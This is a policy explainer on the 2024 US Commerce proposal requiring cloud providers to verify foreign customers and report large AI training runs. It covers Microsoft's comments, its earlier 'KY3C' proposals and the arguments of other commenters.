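# Microsoft's 2024 comments on the proposed US rule for identifying foreign cloud customers

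## What the proposed rule would have required

On January 29, 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and notify the government when one might train a large AI model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs US export controls, issued the proposal and took public comments until April 29. Microsoft, which would have had to comply, filed comments on the last day asking for narrower requirements.

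The rule concerned infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which a customer rents processing power, storage or networks to run its own software, and the provider maintains the machines. A customer might rent anything from a single virtual server for a website to a warehouse of specialized chips. BIS wanted to impose a know-your-customer (KYC) requirement, a duty on a business to establish who its customer is. Duo Security, a security company, traced the idea to financial services, where firms must identify customers before serving them.

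In its 2024 proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that foreign hackers rent servers from American companies to steal data, spy, or target critical infrastructure. It said that they can quickly replace those servers with others, which makes them hard for investigators to track. According to BIS, some go through foreign resellers, which sell a US provider's cloud services to their own customers and may not record who those customers are. A subpoena to the American provider may then yield nothing about the attacker. BIS also raised a newer concern, that such actors could rent enough computing power to train AI models that would help with their attacks. It admitted that it could not say with certainty how many attacks had involved rented American servers.

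### Two executive orders

The identity check goes back to Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. The order, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (White House, 2021), gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose regulations requiring US providers to verify foreign account holders. It also called for "special measures" to cut off or restrict certain foreign accounts, and it allowed exemptions for providers with good security practices. It did not mention AI. Its legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents wide power over foreign transactions during a declared emergency.

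Commerce had not proposed a rule when the 180 days ended in July 2021. In September it published an advance notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), a request for advice that comes before any draft rule. Commerce asked whether providers could check foreigners without checking everybody, whether they knew who was using services sold through resellers, and how European privacy law would affect the records. It received 21 comments. Several commenters wanted a "risk-based" approach that left providers free to design their own checks, and BIS later adopted that approach.

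Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), added the remaining requirements. Section 4.2(c) directed Commerce to require a report when a foreign person uses a US provider, or a foreign reseller of its services, to train a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Section 4.2(d) directed it to make providers ensure that their foreign resellers also verify customers' identities. In a message to Congress, the White House presented both subsections as further steps under the existing cyber emergency, so they had the same legal basis as the identity check. The January 2024 proposal carried out both Biden's order, which has since been revoked, and Trump's, which supplied the identity check, the exemption and the special measures.

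### The customer identification program

The proposed rule would have required each US provider of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to write and follow a customer identification program, which sets out its procedures for collecting and verifying customers' identity information. The requirement covered American resellers but not the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Resellers could have adopted the program of the company whose services they resell. The rule's broad definition of IaaS included free trials, virtual private servers, whole physical machines, content delivery networks and proxy services, but not domain name registration.

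Providers would first have to separate foreign customers from US persons. A US person is any US citizen or permanent resident, any entity organized under US law (including its foreign branches), or anyone located in the United States. Everyone else is foreign. The same test applies to each beneficial owner, meaning an individual who exercises "substantial control" over the customer or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. BIS did not define substantial control and asked commenters what it should mean. An account falls outside the program only if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, so the program would cover a Delaware company if a German living in Berlin owned 30 percent of it. Providers would have to use reasonable diligence to check a customer's claim to be a US person, which in practice means collecting some information from every customer.

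From a foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner the provider must obtain, at a minimum:

- a name and address, the places from which the customer will use the service and, for an entity, its jurisdiction and beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a virtual currency wallet;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses that the customer uses to reach or administer the account, with dates and times.

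Trump's order had also listed national identification numbers. BIS left them out after the 2021 comments, concluding that verifying them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary to establish identity.

The provider would then have to verify each customer's identity through documents, other methods, or both. It could choose the method as long as its procedures let it form a "reasonable belief" about who each customer is. It would also have to specify when it would refuse, restrict, monitor, or close an account if verification failed, and how it would help a legitimate customer who failed the check. The proposed rule is not quite consistent on timing. It calls for verification before an account opens, but also lets the provider set terms for using an account while verification continues. BIS asked for comments on whether to permit this early access.

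The provider would have to keep the resulting records for two years after the account was closed or last accessed, and limit which employees and outsiders could see them. The records would stay with the provider in case law enforcement asked for them, and would not routinely go to the government. BIS would receive an annual certification form describing the program: the verification tools, the methods for detecting malicious activity and large training runs, the number of customers, a list of all foreign resellers, and details of any foreign accounts still unverified. BIS could also demand the written program within ten days, assess a provider's compliance and request an audit. It expected to give companies one year from publication of a final rule to comply.

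The proposed rule cannot bind foreign resellers directly, so it puts the duty on the American company that supplies them. That company must ensure that each foreign reseller has a written program meeting the same standards for collection, verification and records, and must file the reseller's certifications along with its own. If there is evidence that a reseller has no working program or is making no good-faith effort to prevent malicious use, the company must take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, it must end the relationship within 30 days.

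### Exemption, special measures and penalties

A provider could be exempted from the customer identification program if it ran an abuse deterrence program instead. It would have to identify "red flags", such as suspicious identity evidence or anomalous account activity, watch for them, and respond, for example by contacting the customer, suspending the account or notifying the police. A board committee or senior manager would have to approve and oversee the program. The Secretary of Commerce would decide whether to grant the exemption after consulting the heads of defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence, and would consider the provider's cooperation with investigators and its participation in an industry consortium for sharing threat data. The Secretary could revoke the exemption at any time. A provider could also seek an exemption for a particular foreign reseller. An exemption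 would not remove the duty to file the AI training report.

The special measures were the only part of the rule aimed directly at shutting customers out. The Secretary could prohibit or set conditions on accounts held by people in a foreign jurisdiction where significant numbers of foreign persons obtain or resell American IaaS for malicious cyber activity. The Secretary could also act against a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Either measure would lapse after 365 days unless renewed, and the Secretary would first have to consider whether it put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage. The document gives two different dates for when a measure would apply. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security states that a determination would take effect 30 days after publication, but under the regulatory text, providers would not have to act until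 180 days after the determination.

The emergency powers statute sets the penalties. A civil penalty could reach the greater of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A willful violation is a crime, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

### The AI training report

The proposed rule would have required a provider to report to BIS when it had "knowledge" that a foreign person, or someone acting for one, had entered a transaction that would or could lead to the training of a covered model. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. Willful blindness can be enough to establish it, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn.

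The duty covers large AI models with "potential capabilities" that someone could use for malicious cyber activity. To fit the rule's definition, a model must have the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or other "technical parameters of concern", and it must have capabilities that could aid or automate some part of a cyberattack. Those capabilities range from finding software vulnerabilities to social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. The definition also lists generating disinformation. The rule takes its definition of a dual-use foundation model from Biden's order. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

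The proposed definition did not specify which models would require a report. BIS planned to set the technical conditions later, in interpretive rules that would change with the technology. It mentioned the amount of computing used in pre-training as a possible condition, but the proposal gave no number. In *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the law firm Morrison Foerster read the definition as potentially covering every sufficiently large model. Providers were therefore commenting on a reporting duty without knowing how often they would have to report.

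BIS gave examples of covered transactions. In the simplest, a foreign company signs a contract to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one, partly in cloud credits, and has reason to believe that the credits will go toward training such a model. A transaction could also become covered midway if changes to the training procedure or new insight into the model's capabilities gave the provider reason to believe that the model would qualify.

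The report has two parts. One identifies the foreign person, with much the same details as the identity check, including the ultimate beneficial owner. The other describes the training run:

- the estimated number of computational operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- training practices, including the model of the main AI chips;
- policies for protecting the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs;
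- any security incidents in the past four years that led to unauthorized access to weights or source code, or to other major damage.

The provider must file a report within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning that it has occurred. A foreign reseller has the same 15 days to report to its American provider, which must pass the report to BIS within 30 days of the transaction. The provider must answer follow-up questions within 15 days of BIS asking, and correct any error within 15 days of learning of it.

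The reporting provisions would not have given BIS the power to approve or stop a training run. After a compliance assessment, however, BIS could have recommended remedies or reviewed the transaction under Commerce's existing supply-chain rules.

*Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists the identity program and the AI training report as separate requirements. The identity check would have depended on who the customer was, regardless of how they used the servers. What the customer might train would have triggered the report, which would have included the customer's name and gone to the government.

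### An example

Suppose Tarn Mapping, an invented Norwegian company, rents servers from a reseller in Oslo that has an account with an American provider. Before Tarn rents any servers, the provider has already verified the reseller as a foreign customer, made sure it has a customer identification program, and listed it on the certification form.

Tarn first wants a server for its website. The reseller collects Tarn's details and verifies the identities of the company and its founder, who owns 60 percent. It does not have to verify an investor who owns 10 percent and has no substantial control. No one has to file an AI training report, and neither the American provider nor BIS needs to know Tarn's name. The same is true if Tarn later trains a small model to recognize roads in satellite images, because the model does not meet the technical conditions for reporting.

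Then Tarn signs up for a large cluster of chips to train a general-purpose language model that does meet the conditions. The reseller must report this to the provider within 15 days, and the provider must report it to BIS. Tarn does not repeat the identity check, apart from the periodic re-verification that every foreign customer faces. If the reseller fails to report and does not correct the failure, the provider must suspend all service to the reseller, which could also disrupt customers who have nothing to do with AI.

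If the reseller had an exemption based on an abuse deterrence program, it would not have to do an identity check for the website. It would still have to file the report on the language model, and would have to gather most of the same identity details to complete it.

### BIS's estimate of the cost

BIS estimated the annualized cost to American companies at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide largely because the agency did not know how many companies sell IaaS. The low figure assumes 25 providers, and the high figure adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in a 2020 census count, for a total of 1,837, although BIS thought most of those resellers probably did not resell IaaS. Neither figure includes foreign resellers' compliance costs, and BIS lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits.

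The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) estimated in its cost tables that each identity check would cost $39, for about 20 minutes of a manager's time. It assumed that a provider would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed a check. The bureau also wrote in the same document that four large providers dominate the market. Even 1,000 new foreign accounts a year is probably far too low an estimate for a company of Microsoft's size.

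## What Microsoft asked for, and what it had said before

Microsoft asked the Commerce Department to reduce the customer data that the rule would make cloud providers collect. Friedman (2024) reported on Microsoft's comment letter in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, which the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity published a month after Microsoft filed the letter. The company wanted Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and keep only the collection with the "greatest potential" to be useful. The full letter was unavailable, so these quotations are the only evidence here of Microsoft's requests. They don't show which data Microsoft wanted to drop or which customers it wanted the rule to cover. They also don't show its position on foreign resellers, the exemption for abuse deterrence programs,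 or the AI training report.

Commerce could ease a requirement that was merely "burdensome" by asking for fewer items or allowing more time. Those changes would not fix an "ineffective" requirement, because the records still would not help anyone stop or trace an attacker. Microsoft evidently thought some customer data would help, since it wanted to keep some. Friedman also described the company as arguing for "targeted" KYC requirements, which suggests that it accepted some duty to check customers. Microsoft had been less accommodating in 2021.

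### The 2021 comments

The Department of Commerce (2021) took comments on its advance notice until October 25. A week later, Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for 'risk-based approach' to prevent abuse* covered the replies from Microsoft and Google Cloud. Both companies wanted Commerce to walk back the proposal, arguing that their existing measures against abuse and intrusions met the government's objectives.

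Microsoft wrote that it was "concerned" about the order's reliance on American providers "to verify national identity". It cited the sophistication of the attackers and unspecified "constraints that exist". Microsoft was presumably worried that a government-backed hacking group can obtain convincing identity documents and that a cloud company has few ways to check them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security met part of this objection in 2024 when it dropped national identification numbers and let providers decide how to verify identities. It also gave some weight to the claim that existing measures were enough by including an exemption for abuse deterrence programs. But it kept the basic requirement to establish every foreign customer's identity, and Microsoft still considered some of the data collection ineffective. Between the two filings, however, the company had begun to advocate publicly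 for customer checks for AI.

### The 2023 blueprint

Microsoft set out its plan for those checks in May 2023. The source is Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a policy paper with a foreword by Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president. It took its model from banking, where KYC, as Microsoft described it, covers risk profiles and the monitoring of transactions as well as identity checks. Microsoft proposed a version for AI that it called KY3C, with duties to know one's cloud, customers and content:

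- **Know your cloud.** The developer of a powerful AI model would have to know the cloud on which the model runs. In practice, it would have to use a data center with a government license.
- **Know your customers.** In some cases, such as sensitive uses, the company that deals directly with a customer would have to know who is using the model. That company might be the model's developer, the provider of an application built on it, or the cloud operator.
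- **Know your content.** The public would be able to recognize AI-generated material, such as a video, from a label or other mark.

The second duty is the closest to the Commerce rule, but it would apply to far fewer activities. Microsoft wrote of customers "accessing the model". Someone who rents a server to host a website, or to send stolen data through, is not accessing an AI model. Even for powerful models, Microsoft proposed that cloud operators check customers only "in certain instances". It said that deciding who should collect and keep which customer data would take more thought.

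The plan covered what Microsoft called highly capable models, a small group at the frontier of the technology. These models are trained on internet-scale data and can perform new tasks without further preparation. The paper's main example was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Microsoft wanted to exempt the many less advanced models.

Microsoft acknowledged that it was difficult to draw the line between the two groups. The amount of computing used in training is easy to measure, but it is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, and more efficient methods would make it less reliable. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would last longer but need more research. Microsoft suggested starting with a computing threshold and moving to a capability threshold "in short order". It promised to share its technical knowledge with governments to help them set one.

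The customer checks were part of a larger licensing system that Microsoft supported. The week before, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress to require licenses for the most capable models. Microsoft endorsed the idea and called for a new agency to run the system. Developers might have to give advance notice of large training runs, assess their models for dangerous capabilities, and let outside experts test them before release. The operators of the data centers would also need licenses, with conditions on cybersecurity, physical security and possibly compliance with export controls.

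Microsoft thought data center operators could also help the agency find unlicensed work. An operator that knew its customers could give regulators more confidence that a developer held the right licenses. As "one possible approach", Microsoft suggested reporting substantial uses of computing consistent with large training runs, so that a regulator could investigate. This resembles the later AI training report, except that Microsoft did not limit the idea to foreign customers.

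These obligations would have fallen partly on Microsoft, which had built a supercomputer in Iowa with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips for OpenAI's exclusive use, and which ran GPT-4 on its Azure cloud. Microsoft proposed them in general terms and gave no cost estimate.

Microsoft (2023) returned to the subject that July in a list of voluntary commitments. It promised to support the development of an "expanded 'know-your-customer' concept for AI services", based on the one for high-risk financial services. The list accompanied *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (Microsoft, 2023), which endorsed the commitments that the White House had negotiated with AI companies and added several of Microsoft's own. The know-your-customer commitment did not specify what Microsoft would ask of its own customers, or when.

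### Smith's Senate testimony

Smith brought the proposal to Congress on September 12, 2023, at a hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He supported a framework for AI legislation that the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had drafted. The framework included licenses for high-risk development.

Smith (2023) used more cautious language about customer checks in the written testimony *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* than the blueprint had. Smith wrote that it "might be appropriate" to require cloud operators to know who is accessing a highly capable model, "at least" in high-risk or other sensitive cases. Model developers and operators of highly sensitive applications might also have to know their customers. The purpose was to keep AI companies from unwittingly aiding theft, fraud or other misuse. Smith also raised the need to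 protect privacy and free expression, and argued that targeting the riskiest uses would make it possible to balance these interests.

In a later, broader passage, Smith proposed that the operator of an AI data center should need a license that includes a KYC requirement. He did not limit the requirement to sensitive uses, although he was discussing only the specialized infrastructure behind highly capable models.

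Smith also described how cloud companies were already adapting KYC to cybersecurity. They used digital indicators and machine learning to hunt for attackers, disable their accounts and assess new accounts for the risk of fraud and abuse. This method relies on account activity and signs of fraud at sign-up, so it can work without a passport or a list of a company's owners. Smith wanted to apply a version of it to AI. That approach was quite different from the set list of identity data that Commerce proposed four months later.

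The transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025) shows that Smith was less guarded when answering questions. Senator Marsha Blackburn asked how the industry could combat Chinese influence campaigns. Smith recommended new export controls and the KYC requirements used in banking, adding that "we've been advocates for those". With KYC requirements, Smith said, a company would know who had abused its system and be better placed to stop them. When Blackburn asked whether companies should do more due diligence, Smith said "generally, yes", but suggested looking at which situations carried more risk.

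Senator Jon Ossoff asked what a license should cover. Smith thought it should mostly cover a model's deployment, and compared this to certifying a new airliner before an airline can fly it. He said developers might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended. Ossoff pointed out that models below the frontier could become dangerous too. Smith agreed, and said size alone would not be a good enough test for who needed a license. He gave the example of a small open-source model that did only four things well but could help someone create a virus.

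Another of Smith's answers was directly about foreign customers. He imagined a country about which the US government had "some qualms". In his example, the government might let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, export chips there for a trusted company's data center if the company had a license, checked its customers and blocked certain uses. Blumenthal then warned that foreign organizations could rent computing power to get around export controls, and said that a provider leasing out a supercomputer must make sure its customer was not the Chinese army.

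Microsoft still supported licensing that autumn. In a policy update for the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) called for a globally coordinated system to govern the development and deployment of frontier models, in which developers and regulators would exchange information closely.

### How the 2023 plan differed from the rule

The Commerce rule would have required identity checks for foreign customers who wanted an account, whereas KY3C would have based checks on how powerful the model was and how risky the customer's intended use was.

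| | Microsoft's 2023 proposals | Commerce's 2024 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Users of highly capable models, at least in high-risk or sensitive cases, with no distinction between foreign and American users | Foreign customers of any cloud infrastructure service, including those with foreign beneficial owners |
| Data collected | No list | A minimum list that includes names, addresses, payment details, contact details and IP addresses |
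| Trigger | Access to a powerful model for a sensitive use; for notice to the government, a large training run | A new foreign account; for the AI training report, knowledge that a foreign person's transaction could result in training a covered model |
| Reporting to government | Advance notice of large training runs from developers, and possibly reports on heavy computing use | A report within 15 days on a covered foreign training transaction, and an annual certification of the identity program |

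Each plan would have covered cases that the other did not. If Tarn Mapping, the invented Norwegian company, rented a server for its website, the Commerce rule would require an identity check and KY3C would not. Suppose Tarn later used a hosted model like GPT-4 to help control part of the electricity grid. KY3C would require a check because the model is powerful and the use is sensitive. The Commerce rule probably would not, because Tarn would be sending requests to someone else's model rather than renting machines to run its own software. An American company using the model in the same way would be checked under KY3C but not under the Commerce rule.

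The plans overlap most if Tarn trains a frontier model. Both would then lead to a report to the government, but the triggers differ. The trigger in Microsoft's suggestion for data centers was heavy computing use, which an operator can measure. The trigger in the Commerce rule also depended on what the model might be able to do, and a provider that only rents out the chips may know little about that.

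### Whether the 2024 letter was a retreat

Microsoft can make a good case that it was consistent. In 2023 it wanted checks for a small class of AI models, and Smith asked Congress to focus on the riskiest uses. It never proposed that cloud companies identify every foreign customer. A company could hold that view and still object to collecting the same information from a foreign florist with a website as from a foreign AI laboratory. Microsoft's 2024 request to keep only the most useful data fits both this preference for targeting and its 2021 argument, which favored its existing measures against abuse over formal identity checks.

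Microsoft did not endorse any particular set of data in its 2023 documents either. Its comparison with banking was also narrower than it might seem, since the July commitment referred to "high-risk financial services". Microsoft could say that it had borrowed the general principle of knowing its customers and had always intended to adapt the details.

The argument that Microsoft retreated from its earlier position starts with the same comparison to banks. Microsoft had listed verifying customers' identities first among a bank's know-your-customer (KYC) duties. At the Senate hearing, Smith said that these rules had done "a lot of good" against terrorist and criminal uses of money, though he admitted that nothing was perfect. The Commerce rule took its basic idea from the same banking rules. Seven months after the hearing, when a similar system would have applied to its own customers, Microsoft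 called part of it ineffective.

Smith's spoken answers strengthen this case. The reply to Blackburn was about foreign governments abusing technology. Smith described the benefit of knowing who was behind the abuse, which was close to Commerce's reason for the rule, and did not limit the reply to highly capable models. Smith also told the senators that if a company lost business because it refused to let customers abuse other people's rights, that was "the best reason in the world" to lose it. Anyone listening could reasonably have expected Microsoft to accept some inconvenience from customer checks.

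The case that Microsoft was consistent is stronger on the identity check. Its written proposals are more detailed than Smith's answers, and they tie customer checks to powerful models and sensitive uses. Smith was also speaking at a hearing about AI, and he qualified his answer when Senator Blackburn pressed for a general rule. Microsoft oversold the comparison with banking, since it praised a system built on identity checks while proposing something much more selective. But its request for less data did not reverse a specific proposal it had made. In 2021 it had wanted Commerce to back away from the whole approach, so asking for a targeted version moved it, if anything, closer to the government's position.

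The AI training report would be a harder test of Microsoft's consistency. In 2023 the company had supported a licensing system that went further than the Commerce rule, because a regulator could have refused permission to deploy a model, while the rule's reporting provisions gave Commerce no power to stop a training run. Microsoft had also suggested reporting large training runs to a regulator. If it objected in its 2024 letter to the missing technical threshold, that would be consistent with the blueprint, in which it had called for a threshold and offered to help set it. If it opposed any reporting of large foreign training runs, it would have abandoned its own earlier suggestion.

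## The arguments over identity checks and AI training reports

Microsoft's letter was one of nearly 500 comments on the rule, according to Friedman in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*. Many other commenters explained their reasoning at length, including BSA, a software trade group to which Microsoft belongs. BSA's letter is not evidence of Microsoft's own position.

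### Evasion

Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that an identity check works only if customers tell the truth about who and where they are, and that capable attackers lie. Hackers working for China, Iran, North Korea and Russia steal legitimate credentials so that they appear to be Americans. The check would miss these most dangerous customers and take money and staff away from detecting them. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) added that attackers could hide behind third parties and that false names could mislead investigators. BSA (2024) made the milder claim that good security practices would do more than collecting customer data.

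The rule would also have given attackers a reason to pose as Americans, since providers would have had to verify only foreign customers. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warned in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) that attackers might recruit Americans to open accounts, or invent American personas and sign up through a US internet address.

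Many objectors relied on *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), a report by the president's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC). The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized companies such as web hosts and data centers, quoted the report's finding that identity checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers. But the committee also reported that it had not heard of "any rigorous studies" comparing ways to tell foreign abusers from domestic ones, so its finding was an untested judgment. SIIA knew of no major cloud provider that ran a program like the one Commerce proposed. The coalition treated this lack of evidence as a fatal flaw in the rule, but the same lack of evidence makes it hard to be confident that the checks would fail.

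The best reply came from Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They accepted that identity checks would not stop every attacker, but called them an "important and appropriate first step". They argued that names, payment details and IP addresses would help providers identify suspicious customers, and that having to supply them might deter some attackers.

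The evasion argument is convincing for state-backed hackers, who can easily obtain a false identity. It is weaker for ordinary criminals, who would have to buy or steal a new one each time a provider closed their account. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) also cites Volt Typhoon, an allegedly Chinese-backed hacking group that works through hijacked routers and cameras. Checking cloud customers would not stop that kind of attack, but it could still help against attackers who rent servers.

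Some of them rent through resellers, as BIS feared. *Bulletproof Defense*, a later guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes hosting companies that cater to criminals and increasingly resell infrastructure they have leased or stolen from legitimate providers. Checks on resellers might expose the leasing but not the theft.

### Checking everyone to find the foreigners

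The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that a rule about foreign customers would in practice cover everyone. A provider cannot know who is foreign until it has checked, and a mistake could cost it $250,000 or more, so a cautious provider would verify every customer. BSA and CCIA made the same argument. The Consumer Choice Center (2024), an advocacy group, worried about people who rent servers to store their own documents and photos.

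The Bureau of Industry and Security had tried to limit this problem by requiring full identity verification only for foreign customers. That would save some work, since asking for an address is easier than confirming it. But under the regulatory text, providers would still have to verify that the other customers were US persons.

BIS did not specify what would prove that a customer was a US person. The digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) pointed out that a driver's license would not establish citizenship or permanent residence, because foreign visitors can get one. CDT thought this left little besides passports, green cards and possibly birth certificates. It overlooked that the rule also counted anyone located in the United States as a US person, so proof of location might have been enough. Still, the coalition had good reason to fear that providers would demand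 more documents than BIS intended.

The coalition suggested letting providers treat a business customer as American if the customer had a US billing address, signed up from a US IP address, or certified that it was a US person. It also suggested exempting mass-market services altogether. These changes would spare most ordinary customers from identity checks, but they would also let in the attackers posing as Americans that the Institute for Security and Technology had described. Voci's proposal to check only customers from countries of concern, or at least to exempt those from allied countries, has a similar weakness, because an attacker who can pose as an American can probably also pose as someone from an allied country such as Canada.

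CCIA and the coalition also doubted that Commerce could use the emergency powers statute to make American companies collect data from American customers, because the statute covers transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. Commerce could answer that it cannot regulate foreign accounts without some way of finding them.

The industry groups thought BIS had greatly underestimated the cost. SIIA noted that American banks spent about 5.2 percent of their revenue on KYC compliance in 2019. Applying that share to the cloud infrastructure industry's $48.6 billion in revenue gave $2.5 billion a year, more than 14 times BIS's highest estimate. The coalition cited a survey in which banks put the cost of a single review at $500 to $4,500, compared with BIS's estimate of $39. But both groups argued elsewhere that banks were a poor comparison for cloud companies. A more useful estimate came from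 one of the coalition's members, which expected a smaller company to need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up a program. By comparison, BIS's highest estimate works out to about $93,000 a year per provider.

### Privacy

The two-year retention rule would leave providers holding personal data on every foreign customer, though few of them would have done anything wrong. The records would attract thieves and government demands. CDT concluded that the requirement was out of proportion to the risk. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) also warns of government orders and cyberattacks. CCIA added that foreign governments could demand records from resellers or copy the American rule to target dissidents and journalists.

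CDT was worried about Americans too. It expected many providers to keep copies of Americans' passports and other documents to show auditors that they had checked customers' identities. It wanted BIS to require providers to destroy the copies promptly after confirming that a customer was a US person. BSA wanted to cut the retention period for customer records from two years to 90 days.

The case for keeping records longer is that investigators may not discover an attack for months. If an attacker closed an account in January and the victim noticed the theft in June, the provider would already have deleted the evidence under a 90-day limit. BIS also believed that many providers already collected the required data. If so, the rule would add less to the risk. The agency had also asked for comments on securely deleting Americans' records.

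BIS could have met much of this objection by redrafting the rule. CDT asked it to require less data for less time and to specify which documents would be enough, but not to abandon identity checks. CDT and CCIA also thought the rule would conflict with the European Union's limits on keeping unnecessary personal data, a problem that would be harder to fix. BIS answered only that the data were either unprotected or covered by an exemption.

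### Losing customers to foreign providers

*Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (Friedman, 2024) quoted the company's warning about "potentially driving customers to foreign cloud infrastructure providers" and "less secure on-premises infrastructure", meaning computers that customers run themselves. The rule would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals, so attackers and customers who disliked the identity checks could switch providers. SIIA argued that such moves would hurt security as well as business, because foreign providers might be less experienced at detecting abuse and less willing to help American investigators.

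It is hard to tell how many customers would leave. BSA, SIIA and Voci all predicted losses but did not estimate their size. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at about two-thirds of a world market worth roughly $180 billion. A company that already runs its systems on one of those clouds would probably find it easier to complete the identity checks than to move. New customers could more easily choose another provider, especially if they had to wait for approval. BSA wanted providers to be allowed to give new customers access while the checks continued.

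Feldgoise and Dohmen agreed that attackers could move to foreign providers with weaker checks. They wanted BIS to persuade allies to adopt similar requirements, but did not think the American identity checks should wait.

### Making the exemption workable

The Institute for Security and Technology wanted the exemption to be the default. Providers would run abuse deterrence programs, which watch for suspicious behavior, and would need a customer identification program only if those efforts failed. The institute thought this monitoring would do more over time than identity checks to make American clouds hard for attackers to use, especially if providers joined a consortium.

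The proposed exemption, however, was risky for providers. Commerce set no deadline for a decision, gave few standards, and could revoke an exemption at any time. A provider that lost its exemption would immediately be breaking the law because it had no identity program. CCIA predicted that many companies would choose identity programs, which it considered ineffective, simply because they were legally safer.

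The institute proposed that Commerce pause the one-year compliance period while a provider made a good-faith effort to build a program, publish the minimum contents of an acceptable program, and let providers fix problems before losing an exemption. Voci also wanted written reasons, appeals, and at least two years for providers to set up an identity program after Commerce ruled on an exemption.

Some commenters had told Commerce in 2021 that there should be no exemptions, because they defeated the purpose of Trump's order. The order was meant to identify customers, and monitoring can stop an account without revealing who is behind it. But identity still mattered under the proposed exemption. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that the red flags included suspicious identity documents, which a provider would see only if it asked for documents. The institute's changes would have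 made the exemption more predictable without forcing Commerce to accept weak programs. They were also compatible with CSET's case for identity checks, since providers without a good monitoring program would still have had to check identities.

### What a provider can see

CCIA (2024) and ten other associations asked Commerce to put the AI training report in a separate rule, and BSA made the same request. One objection was that providers could not supply the information the report had to cover, such as training practices and past security breaches. SIIA said that a provider normally sees only how much computing capacity a customer uses and on what kind of infrastructure. BSA added that contracts often bar providers from looking at customers' data. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition went further, saying that providers could not know whether a customer was training a model at all.

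Allison and Triolo agreed that providers would have to ask customers for much of this information, but noted that providers can see when someone is using a lot of computing power. The reporting duty also depended on knowledge, so a provider that honestly did not know about a training run would not have had to report it.

A hypothetical example shows what a provider could infer from its own records. Suppose a foreign company wants to train a model using 10^26 FLOP, or arithmetic operations, the reporting threshold that BSA proposed. It rents chips that can each perform up to 10^15 FLOP per second but in practice do 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. With 10,000 chips, the total is 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so the training takes 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. With 40,000 chips, it takes about 72 days.

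| | 10,000 chips | 40,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Useful FLOP per second | 4 × 10^18 | 1.6 × 10^19 |
| Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | About 289 days | About 72 days |
| Chip-hours rented by then | About 69 million | About 69 million |
| FLOP completed after 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26, if training continues |

The provider knows how many chips each customer has rented and for how long. From the chips' maximum speed, it can calculate that 10^26 FLOP would take at least 28 million chip-hours. It can rule out any customer who has rented less, which would be almost all of them, without asking them anything.

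For a customer above that level, the provider needs to know what the chips are being used for and their utilization, meaning the share of their maximum speed that goes into useful work. The customer might be running a finished model for the public or simulating the weather. If it is training a model but getting only 2 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second from each chip, 69 million chip-hours will produce only half of 10^26 FLOP. A long, steady load on one cluster would suggest that the customer is training a model, but the provider would have to ask to be sure.

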